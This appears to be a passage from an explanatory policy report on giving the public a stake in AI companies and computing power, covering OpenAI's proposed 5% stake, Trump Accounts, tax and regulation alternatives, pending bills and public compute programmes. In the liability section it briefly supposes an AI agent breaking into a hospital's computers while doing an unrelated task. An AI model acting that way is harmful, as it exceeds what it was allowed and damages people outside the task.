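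However, the paper doesn't specify who would pay. Altman named a tax rate in 2021, but OpenAI later wanted policymakers and AI companies to work out together "how to best seed the Fund", in a passage Gardels quotes. If companies gave the fund shares or paid a tax in them, citizens would be richer immediately. But if the government borrowed money to buy the shares at the market price, citizens would also owe the debt, and would gain only if the shares earned more than the interest.

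OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and had received more than 400 responses by June. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, reads the paper as marketing by a company under pressure from competitors and from its planned stock market listing. Still, parts of the paper go against OpenAI's immediate interest. In it, OpenAI warns that the gains may go to "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as The Decoder reports. OpenAI also proposes shifting taxes towards capital and the gains from AI, as summarised in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, so it wasn't offering the fund as a substitute for taxation.

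President Trump took up the idea in public on 5 June, telling reporters on Air Force One that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump to meet with AI companies as White House explores public stake*. He said Americans would benefit from AI's success and would therefore "like it better". Five days later he predicted that the companies would agree to give something back and that the public would "become very rich", according to the Miami Herald's *Trump says he thinks AI companies will agree to 'giving back'*.

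Altman had pitched the idea directly to Trump in 2025, according to a NOTUS report cited by TRT World. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, Trump said the other companies would all come to a White House meeting within days, but nobody had scheduled one, and his remarks surprised some of them. Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put more emphasis on taxes.

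By July Altman was suggesting that each leading developer donate a 5% stake, as the first section mentioned. OpenAI's 5% was worth $42.6 billion at its valuation then, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), and would be worth $62.5 billion at its November valuation. The talks were still at a "conceptual" stage in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*.

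A one-time gift of 5% is far smaller than the tax Altman suggested in 2021, which would have collected about 5% in its first two years at the full rate and then continued. The gift also shrinks as a percentage whenever the company issues more shares, unless the agreement prevents this.

If OpenAI issued new shares to fund the stake, the OpenAI Foundation would bear about a quarter of the cost, or some $16 billion at November's valuation. Part of the gift to Americans would therefore come from a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to benefit all of humanity.

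### One fund or many accounts

In June, the US had no legal mechanism for giving the public a stake in companies like OpenAI, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). A government fund would probably need a new law. But the US already had a new kind of personal investment account, which Mallaby mentions as one possible place to hold the shares.

Trump Accounts, which opened for contributions in July 2026, are for children under 18. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. Families and employers can add up to $5,000 a year between them, and charities and governments can give additional money to large groups of children. The money must go into low-fee funds that track a broad index of mostly American companies. Children normally can't withdraw the money before the year they turn 18, and from then on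 the account follows roughly the same rules as an ordinary retirement account.

Children with these accounts probably already own tiny pieces of OpenAI through Microsoft, and of Anthropic through Amazon and Alphabet. But OpenAI couldn't put its own shares into the accounts, because the law allows only index funds. It would have to sell the shares and donate the cash, or Congress would have to change the law. Donating cash would spread the children's risk, but most of the money would be invested in companies that don't develop AI.

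The accounts also leave out the people who most immediately need a hedge. A 45-year-old who loses a job to AI has no Trump Account and can't take money out of a child's. Gardels instead favours universal accounts, which would give every citizen a share in the compounding returns that the richest tenth of Americans already enjoy. Altman's 2021 plan is similar but covers only adults.

The table compares these schemes with Bruenig's plan from the previous section.

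| Scheme | Who is covered | Can people sell? | Who votes the shares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruenig's social wealth fund | Every adult | No | The fund |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Every citizen | Not settled | Not settled |
| American Equity Fund | Every citizen over 18 | Probably, once they receive the shares | Not settled |
| Trump Accounts | Children under 18 | Not before the year they turn 18 | The managers of the index funds |

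A pooled fund can cover people who aren't born yet more easily than individual accounts can. If OpenAI divided a single gift of shares among today's citizens, a child born next year would get nothing. A fund can keep the shares and pay each new generation. Accounts can do the same only if someone keeps adding money, as Altman's yearly tax would.

Whether people should be able to sell is harder to decide. Someone with debts or a sick child may have good reasons to want cash now, and a share they can never sell is worth less to them. But if most people sell early, they won't have the hedge when they need it. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many people quickly sold theirs for very little. Altman's compromise would let people sell the shares they have received but not future ones, so someone who sold everything this year would still get new shares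 next year.

Individual accounts would give ordinary people little say in the companies. In an index fund, the managers usually cast the votes. If people held the shares directly, few would bother to vote on a holding worth a few hundred dollars. A pooled fund could vote all its shares together, which would give it more influence but also give politicians more reason to want control of it. If the goal is only to share the money, the simplest solution is to give the public non-voting shares, like those that Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic.

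### What OpenAI would get in return

Altman says he is offering a stake because it is the best way to share the gains from AI (The Irish Times, *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake*, 2026). The 2021 essay supports this, since it shows him calling for public ownership of shares long before OpenAI needed to please the Trump administration, and on terms that would have cost large companies much more.

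Sebastian Mallaby suspects a different motive. OpenAI was losing money and planning to list its shares, and he thinks Altman wanted to signal to investors that the government would help the company win contracts and stay in business. Investors might then see the stake as an implicit backstop, expecting the government to rescue OpenAI even though it had not promised to. Mallaby points to Intel, in which the government took a stake of about 10% in 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then reportedly called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to use Intel's chips. Intel's shares rose by almost 400% within a year or so, far more than other chipmakers' shares.

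Later events only partly fit this reading. OpenAI raised money privately in November with no announced government stake, so it evidently didn't need one to attract investors. But it had to accept a lower valuation than it wanted, so government backing could still have been useful.

A milder suspicion is that OpenAI wanted political protection. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks the government's shareholdings at the Council on Foreign Relations, has compared a stake in OpenAI to political insurance, according to his colleague Rebecca Patterson. Hillman thinks that most of the administration's roughly 30 deals since January 2025 were in strategically important industries, and that such investments make sense where private investors won't provide enough money. AI is strategically important, but its leading developers have no trouble finding private money. That makes a stake in OpenAI hard to justify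 as industrial policy, though the case for sharing wealth doesn't depend on a shortage of capital.

The protection could be valuable because, as Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out, the government would have a financial interest in any decision about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. At November's valuation, a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the holder of a 5% stake more than $6 billion.

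Supporters of these schemes have been open about wanting protection from angry voters. Trump said that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. O'Keefe and colleagues listed it as an advantage of the Windfall Clause that people who received payments would be less likely to demand drastic political action. That would be fine if the payments made up for what people had lost. It would be worse if a small payment persuaded people to accept large losses, and the invented economy suggests that 5% could be such a payment.

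OpenAI's choice of who holds the shares could weaken the suspicion that it is using them to win favour in Washington. If the Treasury held them, the president could sell them, keep them or use them to pressure the company, and OpenAI would have a single powerful shareholder to please. Putting non-voting shares in an independent fund, or in millions of personal accounts, would give the public the same amount of money but win OpenAI much less favour.

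## The case for taxing and regulating without owning

The US government can tax a company's profits and ban its dangerous products without owning any of its shares. Opponents of a public stake want the government to use those powers on AI developers instead. Free-market think tanks make most of the arguments against ownership, though many also dislike new taxes and rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei offers the fullest alternative, proposing to tax those who gain the most from AI and let the government block dangerous models.

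### Competition and free speech

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue that a government with shares in some AI companies would favour them over their rivals. For example, officials might steer contracts towards a company the Treasury partly owned. Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, when nobody knew which companies would last. A government that owned part of Yahoo would have had a reason to protect it from Google.

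American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* adds that businesses might choose an AI supplier for its White House connections rather than its quality. Michael Bloomberg's *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea* (2026) calls OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake a "red flag", because big companies already lobby for rules that disadvantage startups. It also predicts that the public would end up paying for bailouts.

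How much of this applies depends on the plan. Sanders would take half of every company above his threshold, so the government would have no reason to favour one of them over another, though it would have a reason to protect them all from smaller rivals. A gift from OpenAI alone would create the favouritism that Cato describes.

The worry about speech is more specific to AI. People ask chatbots about politics, medicine and history, so whoever influences the companies also influences what people read. Bloomberg fears propaganda, while Huddleston and DeHaven fear that officials could limit criticism of the government or get access to users' data. The First Amendment restricts what officials can order a private company to publish, but a government-appointed director could press for the same thing in a closed board meeting.

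R Street, another free-market think tank, argues that even a minority stake gives a government this kind of power. Its best example is Renault, whose board wanted to keep one vote per share in 2015, although a new French law gave long-term shareholders double votes. The French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and defeated the board's proposal. After Airbus's A380 airliner fell two years behind schedule, the French president and the German chancellor bargained over which country's factories would lose jobs.

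R Street also blames Germany's slow broadband rollout on the government's stake in Deutsche Telekom, and contrasts the rollout with faster progress in Scandinavia. This is a poor comparison, since the Norwegian and Swedish governments were the largest shareholders in their national telephone companies.

None of these cases involves non-voting shares. If an independent fund held a non-voting stake, officials would have no director to instruct, which answers most of the objection about speech. It only partly answers the objection about favouritism, because the government would still gain whenever the company won a contract. A government can also pressure a developer without owning a stake in it, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

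Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if executives are right about how many livelihoods their products will ruin, they can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. That may be a good reply to shareholders, but it doesn't address Bloomberg's objection, which is about the power a government would gain over everyone else.

### A separate tool for each goal

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in 1952 that a government needs at least as many independent policy tools as it has goals. Opponents of ownership can apply this to AI. Congress can set a tax rate to raise money and pass a safety law to reduce risk, and it can later change either one without changing the other.

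Owning voting shares ties the public's financial gains to its oversight of the technology. If the public owned half of a $1 trillion developer and the public's directors voted for a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth, the public fund would lose $50 billion. A regulator that owned no shares could order the same delay without losing money, and Congress could raise any lost revenue from other sources.

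This is a good argument against using one set of shares for both jobs. It is a weaker argument against ownership in general, because the public could hold non-voting shares for the money and leave safety to a regulator. Taxes don't always follow Tinbergen's rule either. Representative Greg Casar wants his proposed tax on AI both to pay for public jobs and to discourage companies from automating existing ones (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). The tax would raise less money if it succeeded in discouraging automation.

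### A government that profits from speed

People who fear an AI catastrophe have a reason to oppose a public stake, because a government that owned shares would lose money if AI development were delayed. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a regulator might hesitate to enforce rules that made the government's shares less valuable. This conflict would be worst if the shares paid for citizens' incomes, because voters would then also have a financial reason to oppose those rules.

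Taxes create a weaker version of the same conflict. Avi-Yonah describes an argument by the economist Dean Baker that the 21% corporate tax already makes the government a partner in every company, sharing its profits and, through deductions, its losses. A tax on AI sales would also raise more money the faster those sales grew. So anyone who rejects public shareholdings because the government would profit from AI has to explain why taxing AI is acceptable. The best answer is probably that tax revenue comes from thousands of companies and changes slowly, whereas a regulator's decision could cut the value of a few public shareholdings by billions in an afternoon.

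Avi-Yonah points out that voters may also blame a government for failing to prevent harm caused by an AI company it partly owns. This could make the government more careful, but it could also give officials a reason to hide near misses.

Governments can want faster AI development without owning shares in AI companies. In September President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), although the government had no announced stake in a leading developer. Refusing shares would therefore leave much of the pressure for speed in place, but that pressure does not justify giving governments a financial motive as well.

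### Amodei's taxes

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the government respond to job losses in stages, beginning by collecting better data and encouraging employment. With wage insurance, for example, someone who lost a $70,000 job and took one at $50,000 would receive the $20,000 difference. Employers could get tax breaks for avoiding layoffs.

If AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, Amodei would go further and support a large part of the workforce with something like a universal basic income. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. In the essay, he gives no rates and doesn't say which companies are relevant. He also mentions "universal capital accounts", so he doesn't rule out citizens owning shares. In January, he had already told fellow billionaires that they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" if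 they didn't support a good tax, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. The big technology companies are profitable, but Ramzanali cites effective tax rates of 1.4% for Amazon, 2.4% for Microsoft and 7.9% for Alphabet, against an official rate of 21%. A public shareholder would have gained from Anthropic's rise in value during 2026, even though an ordinary tax on profits would have raised nothing from the company.

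A capital gains tax falls on investors when they sell their shares, so it can raise money even if the company never makes a profit. The Tax Foundation, a centre-right think tank, points out in Fortune (2026) that the boom in AI shares could produce a lot of taxable gains. But investors choose when to sell, and US law cancels the capital gains tax on shares they still hold when they die. Foreign investors, such as Singapore's GIC, generally owe no US tax when they sell American shares. ITEP, a left-leaning tax institute, wants Congress to end several tax breaks for capital gains and thinks AI makes this more urgent.

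Casar's bill would instead tax sales. Large AI companies would pay tax on their AI revenue or on the value of the tokens they sell, whichever was higher. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. The tax would raise money immediately, even from loss-making developers. A company that used a freely downloadable model would owe the tax itself, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, which could be hard to prove. The Tax Foundation objects that taxing tokens would penalise people for adopting a new technology.

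### Would taxes last?

Advocates of public ownership reply that companies can avoid taxes and politicians can cut them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in a passage that Avi-Yonah quotes, complain that companies tell shareholders how much money they made and then tell the tax authorities they made nothing. A shareholder owns part of the whole company, including any profits it records in Ireland or Bermuda. This is a good argument against relying on a tax on profits, but a weaker one against a tax on sales to American customers, which a company can't escape by recording its profits elsewhere.

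Public shareholdings are harder to remove than taxes in some ways but not others. They would have survived Congress's 2017 vote to cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, but a government can also sell its shares. The US Treasury sold the last of its General Motors shares in 2013, four years after it rescued the company. A later Congress can restore a tax by passing a law, but to recover shares it would usually have to buy them back at the market price. Shares in personal accounts would be safer from politicians, because voters would see them as their own property.

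Another reply is that taxpayers have carried much of the risk and deserve some of the reward. The economist Mariana Mazzucato made a general version of this argument in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). Ramzanali notes that AI grew out of decades of government research and that data centres receive generous tax breaks, and thinks AI has "almost certainly" cost the public purse far more than it has contributed. But a tax on profits also brings in more as profits grow, so the public can share in AI's success without owning shares. The reply works against opponents who would leave the tax system as it is, but not against Bloomberg, who wants to "fix the tax code".

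Bloomberg also argues that people could buy shares themselves once the companies are listed on the stock market (Roytburg, 2026, *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’*). That doesn't help people with no savings, who would suffer most if they lost their jobs.

Many opponents of ownership don't support new AI taxes either. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Roll Call that if the US taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". The Cato Institute (2026) disputes the claim that AI is shifting income from workers to owners and that the tax system makes this worse. If Cato is right, the public needs neither the taxes nor the shares, but if it is wrong, proposing a tax instead of ownership offers the public little, because some of the same opponents would block the tax.

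### Testing, licensing and liability

Amodei bases his safety proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an unsafe aircraft without owning an airline. A qualified outside body would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or withdraw one already on sale. It could use this power only for those four dangers, which would make it harder to punish a company for its politics.

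Liability applies after harm has happened. Suppose an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing an unrelated job for a customer. If the law held the developer responsible, the hospital could sue, and the prospect of large damages would give developers a reason to be careful. Public ownership would weaken this incentive slightly, since a public that owned half the company would bear about $5 billion of a $10 billion award. But no company can pay out more than it is worth, so liability alone can't deter a developer from risking a disaster that would cost many trillions of dollars. That is the main reason to test models before release as well.

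### How far the bills have got

By December, Democrats had introduced several bills to tax AI or protect workers. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would seed a fund with $30 billion and later repay the money from new taxes (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, supports Senator Ron Wyden's bill to extend unemployment benefits (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three safety proposals that were also under consideration.

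| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Casar and two other Democrats | Tax AI sales to pay for jobs in construction and care, at a higher rate when unemployment rises | Introduced in August |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Kelly (Democrat) | Tax AI use, digital advertising and AI companies' excess profits; replace at least 75% of lost wages for 26 weeks | Introduced in September; no cosponsors then |
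| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden and three other Democrats | Pay unemployment benefits for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% | Introduced in October |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Have independent bodies test models; let the government block dangerous ones | Revised version of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require a licence before a company releases an advanced model | New in December |
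| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government testers inside companies; let the government block models; make developers liable | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models improve, and require humans to oversee AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the safety proposals, but most of its rules would take effect only 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

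None of these proposals is law, and supporters of ownership cite Congress's slowness as a reason not to rely on regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September and the House had not voted on any of them. Schiff himself admits in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed to regulate social media. Like Sanders's bill, any proposal that hasn't passed by 3 January will lapse, though Democrats take control of Congress that month and can reintroduce it.

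Industry money is one explanation for the delay. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and colleagues expect AI companies and their opponents to spend far more on the 2028 election than they did on the 2026 midterms. But the money doesn't all go to one side. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its own proposals on testing and job losses.

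Sanders's plan would also have to pass Congress, so Congress's slowness is a poor argument for it. Companies would presumably lobby harder against losing half their equity than against safety tests. A voluntary deal with the president could be faster. Huddleston and DeHaven note that the Trump administration took its existing stakes without clear authority from Congress, though a fund to hold OpenAI's shares would probably still need a law.

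The executive branch has also begun to regulate without waiting for Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing bill would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Public directors could act on dangers that a narrow safety law left out, but so could a regulator with powers as broad as those in the SAFE AI Act, and it could apply one rule to every developer at once.

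## The case for public ownership of computing power

A government could also leave AI developers privately owned and own some of the computing power they depend on. It would collect rent instead of dividends, and it could write safety conditions into the rental contract without needing a board seat.

Compute suits public ownership better than the other inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), point out that large data centres are hard to hide, that their owners can count the chips and shut customers out, and that very few companies can make the chips. A training method has none of these properties, since an employee who leaves still knows it. Compute is also scarce, so people pay rent for it. So far, though, governments have mostly built or bought compute for researchers and small companies, rather than for the frontier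 companies that oversight is aimed at.

### What governments have built

The UK comes closest to state-run compute. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Isambard-AI in Bristol has about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,024 from Intel. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first stage cost £250 million and that 43 universities used it for 414 projects. About two-fifths of users credited it with new products, services or other innovations. A companion study estimates that UK spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1, though the government published it alongside an evaluation of its own programme.

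The gains from public computing power go first to whoever gets time on the machines. The UK government allocates this time by merit and expected impact, but companies backed by its £500 million Sovereign AI fund get dedicated access to Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Because the fund invests in these companies, taxpayers could share in their profits. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that India's government could similarly take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

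The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), mainly connects researchers with computers that belong to federal agencies, universities and more than 25 private partners, according to NSF, the science agency that leads it. NSF announced that one partner, Voltage Park, had promised a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which is about what 114 chips would supply in a year. A public programme that relies on donated computing time has little leverage over the donors. NAIRR is now moving from a pilot to a lasting programme, with $35 million over five years for an operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). That money pays for coordination, training and a web portal. A separate $100 million programme will support regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

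The European Union's plan is much larger. The EU wants private consortia to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", four with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The plan would combine €10 billion of public money with €20 billion of private money, DW (2026) reports.

The public wouldn't get shares in the EU's AI gigafactories in return for its money. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), EU law let governments help pay for construction, but the tender instead commits them to buying time on the finished machines. The builders get a guaranteed customer and keep the profits. The EU's commitment is at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. Only €1 billion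 of the EU money is firm, and another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget. The gigafactories probably don't have confirmed builders yet, since EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists deadlines of 3 December and 4 February 2027.

| Programme | Size | Public money | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AIRR, launch machines | About 6,500 chips | £250 million for the first stage | Free time for approved users |
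| UK AIRR, next machine | 10 MW of power in early 2028, 20–30 MW by 2029/30 | £750 million | Free time for approved users |
| US NAIRR | Varies with what partners offer | $35 million for coordination, $100 million for the hubs programme | Access to other organisations' machines |
| EU gigafactories | At least 600,000 chips if companies build all seven | €2 billion firm, counting the states' minimum share; €10 billion planned | A guaranteed share of computing time |

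The figures for the next UK machine come from *Expression of Interest* (2026), in which the UK's science ministry, DSIT, sought a research organisation to host it. The ministry would still control who may use the machine. At least £400 million of the budget is for novel or specialised chips, largely for running models rather than training them, so the UK isn't trying to rival the leading developers' training clusters.

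### How far behind the public machines are

Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 with 5,448 chips. That month Elon Musk said that xAI was training its models on 230,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, about 42 times as many. Most of xAI's chips were from the same generation as Isambard-AI's, so the comparison is reasonably fair. By April 2026 Isambard-AI still had the same number of chips, while Musk had announced plans for 550,000 newer ones at a second site.

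The UK has promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, according to DSIT (2026). Twenty Isambards would have about 109,000 chips of the same kind, less than half as many as xAI had in 2025. The first stage of a planned campus in Abu Dhabi is a 1,000 MW data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). That is 33 to 50 times the power of the UK's next machine.

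Salmon also describes a study by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of UK demand for advanced compute. That share seems far too high if it refers to computing hours. The same study estimates UK demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year, and Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million chip hours, or about 0.1% of that. The study's survey over-represented people who already use the national machines, which may explain some of the difference.

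Europe's gigafactories would add substantially to its computing power. Together they would have slightly more chips than Musk planned for xAI's second site, but spread across seven locations, and the European Commission aims to have them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Private companies will keep expanding in the meantime.

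### Shares in the companies that supply compute

A government can buy into the companies that make chips or operate data centres instead of running its own machines. In July 2026 the US Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven companies up to $874 million for research, in return for a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in each, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million to put optical connections beside AI processors, and Kepler up to $245 million for a new kind of memory. Another $75 million would go to Extropic, which is developing chips that use random heat fluctuations to calculate.

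The announcement gave no percentages, and the department still had to approve the final awards. NIST reported that the department completed a different award to GlobalFoundries in September, worth up to $375 million, for work that includes a quantum-chip foundry. The legal basis for such stakes is also uncertain. Stoll reports in *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* that Intel shareholders are contesting the department's power to take equity in exchange for grants.

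If these companies succeed, taxpayers will share the gains. But the stakes won't help anyone oversee AI. Kepler can't decide who trains a model on a machine that contains its memory, and a minority shareholder in Kepler has even less say.

A stake in a data-centre operator is more useful, because the operator signs the contracts with AI developers. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investor MGX joined a group that agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, a large American operator, for about $40 billion. A government in that position could argue for safety conditions in every new lease, though it would have to convince co-owners who mainly want to fill the data centres. Sanders's levy would reach much further, since it covers large data-centre businesses as well as developers. His commission could then ask for the same conditions from operators across the industry.

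### A slice of compute for everyone

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might work better than a universal basic income. Each person would get a slice of the computing power behind a future model, which he called GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research.

Giving people compute protects them against a different risk than giving them shares does. If AI became essential to earning a living but too expensive for many people, a guaranteed allotment of compute would preserve their access, while a small dividend might not buy them enough. But if competition made compute very cheap, the allotment would be worth little to anyone who needed money for rent. Most people would probably sell theirs to a business, and the scheme would then be a cash payment that rose and fell with the price of compute.

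Existing public machines couldn't support such a scheme. If Isambard-AI's output were divided equally among the UK's 69 million people, each would get about 41 minutes on one chip per year, worth about $2 at an assumed $3 an hour. If Europe built all seven gigafactories and reserved a third of their time for its 450 million citizens, each would get about four chip-hours a year, worth $12. Private companies would have to provide any meaningful share, either as a gift or because the law required it.

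Altman's version also wouldn't give people any control over how OpenAI trains its models, because they would own time on a model the company had already designed. If they received time on the chips instead, they could run any model they liked, but the government would have to supervise millions of people who each owned a little compute.

### What a lease could require

A public body that rents out computing power could require developers to give notice before any training run above a certain size and to let outside experts test the finished model. Kalash suggests that governments ask for safety testing in return for public support, and that companies place their safety documentation in escrow, where a third party would hold it and release it under agreed conditions.

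A public owner that rents chips to an AI company can learn something about how they are used without reading the company's code. It knows how many chips the company rents and how long they run, so it can calculate the maximum number of operations the company could have carried out. It is harder to tell whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, though large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips in constant communication.

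The US has tried to impose such conditions before. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI made developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Another Biden order, on leasing federal land for AI data centres, called for tenants to help the government evaluate the risks of models developed there. Trump revoked it in July 2025. A signed lease would be harder to undo than an executive order because it binds the tenant until it expires, though a later government could choose not to enforce it.

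If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take all of Isambard-AI about a year and a half. It would take xAI's 230,000 chips less than two weeks. A reporting rule for Isambard-AI's users would therefore cover almost none of the frontier AI work that worries people.

Even a government that owns a lot of computing power has leverage only over companies that can't easily get it elsewhere. Google designs its own AI chips, xAI has its own data centres, and Amazon and Google are both shareholders in Anthropic and suppliers to it. To help fill the planned gigafactories, Europe's tender allows global technology companies to become major customers, and the services they provide there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty", according to the tender text quoted by Open Future. If Europe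 is prepared to relax the sovereignty conditions, which were a main reason for the project, it might also relax safety conditions for the same companies.

Congress could stop developers from seeking out data centres with looser rules by requiring every data centre, public or private, to report large training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. A reporting law covering every data centre would achieve most of what a public lease could, without the government having to buy chips. Public ownership would still put government staff inside the building and, if the lease allowed it, let them stop a tenant's work without waiting for a court. That might matter in an emergency, and also to countries without a leading developer, which could gain some influence over one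 by hosting its machines.

### The landlord's finances

Chips lose value quickly. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's supercomputers in the year to November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. Newer machines are overtaking them, and the ranking probably understates how quickly, since many private AI clusters never enter it. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

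A hypothetical public data centre costs $1 billion, with $700 million spent on chips that last five years and $300 million on a building that lasts twenty. It loses $155 million of its value each year. The table shows how its profit varies under different conditions.

| | Rent | Running costs | Loss of value | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully let, chips last five years | $300m | $80m | $155m | $65m |
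| Rent falls by a fifth | $240m | $80m | $155m | $5m |
| Chips last four years | $300m | $80m | $190m | $30m |
| Rent falls by a fifth and chips last four years | $240m | $80m | $190m | −$30m |
| Chips last seven years | $300m | $80m | $115m | $105m |

The scenario in the last row is possible if compute stays scarce. Technopolis expects UK demand to grow roughly thirtyfold by 2031, and with that much demand owners could rent out even old chips. But compute is a riskier asset than an oil field or a toll road, and the public would have to keep buying new chips to maintain the income.

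The example also shows the conflict of interest that a public landlord would face. If a tenant paying a fifth of the rent left because of a safety condition and nobody replaced it, almost all the profit would disappear. A government that gives computing time away, as the UK does, avoids this conflict but collects no rent to share with citizens.

A government that leases data centers to AI developers seems to have a milder conflict of interest than one that owns shares in a developer. If a regulator delays one dangerous model, a government with a long lease still collects its rent, and if the developer stops paying, another customer can use the chips. But a limit on how much compute the whole industry may use would leave the government with empty buildings, so it would have a strong financial reason to oppose a general slowdown.

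## How much money a public stake would bring each person

The yearly payment from a public stake depends on four numbers:

yearly payment per person = stake × company value × payout rate ÷ population

The stake is the fraction of the companies that the public owns, and the payout rate is the fraction of the fund's value that people receive each year. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff value half of the companies his bill covers at $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. His office rounds this to "more than $1,000". The figure assumes that Congress spends the whole payout on cheques, though the bill also allows spending on health care, education and housing. If only adults received cheques, each would get about $1,300.

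The table applies the same 5% payout to smaller stakes.

| The public's holding | Value | Yearly payout | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every company under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
| 5% of OpenAI, at July's valuation | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of OpenAI, at November's valuation | $62.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $155 billion | $7.8 billion | $23 |
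| 5% of those three and all of Alphabet | $355 billion | $17.8 billion | $52 |

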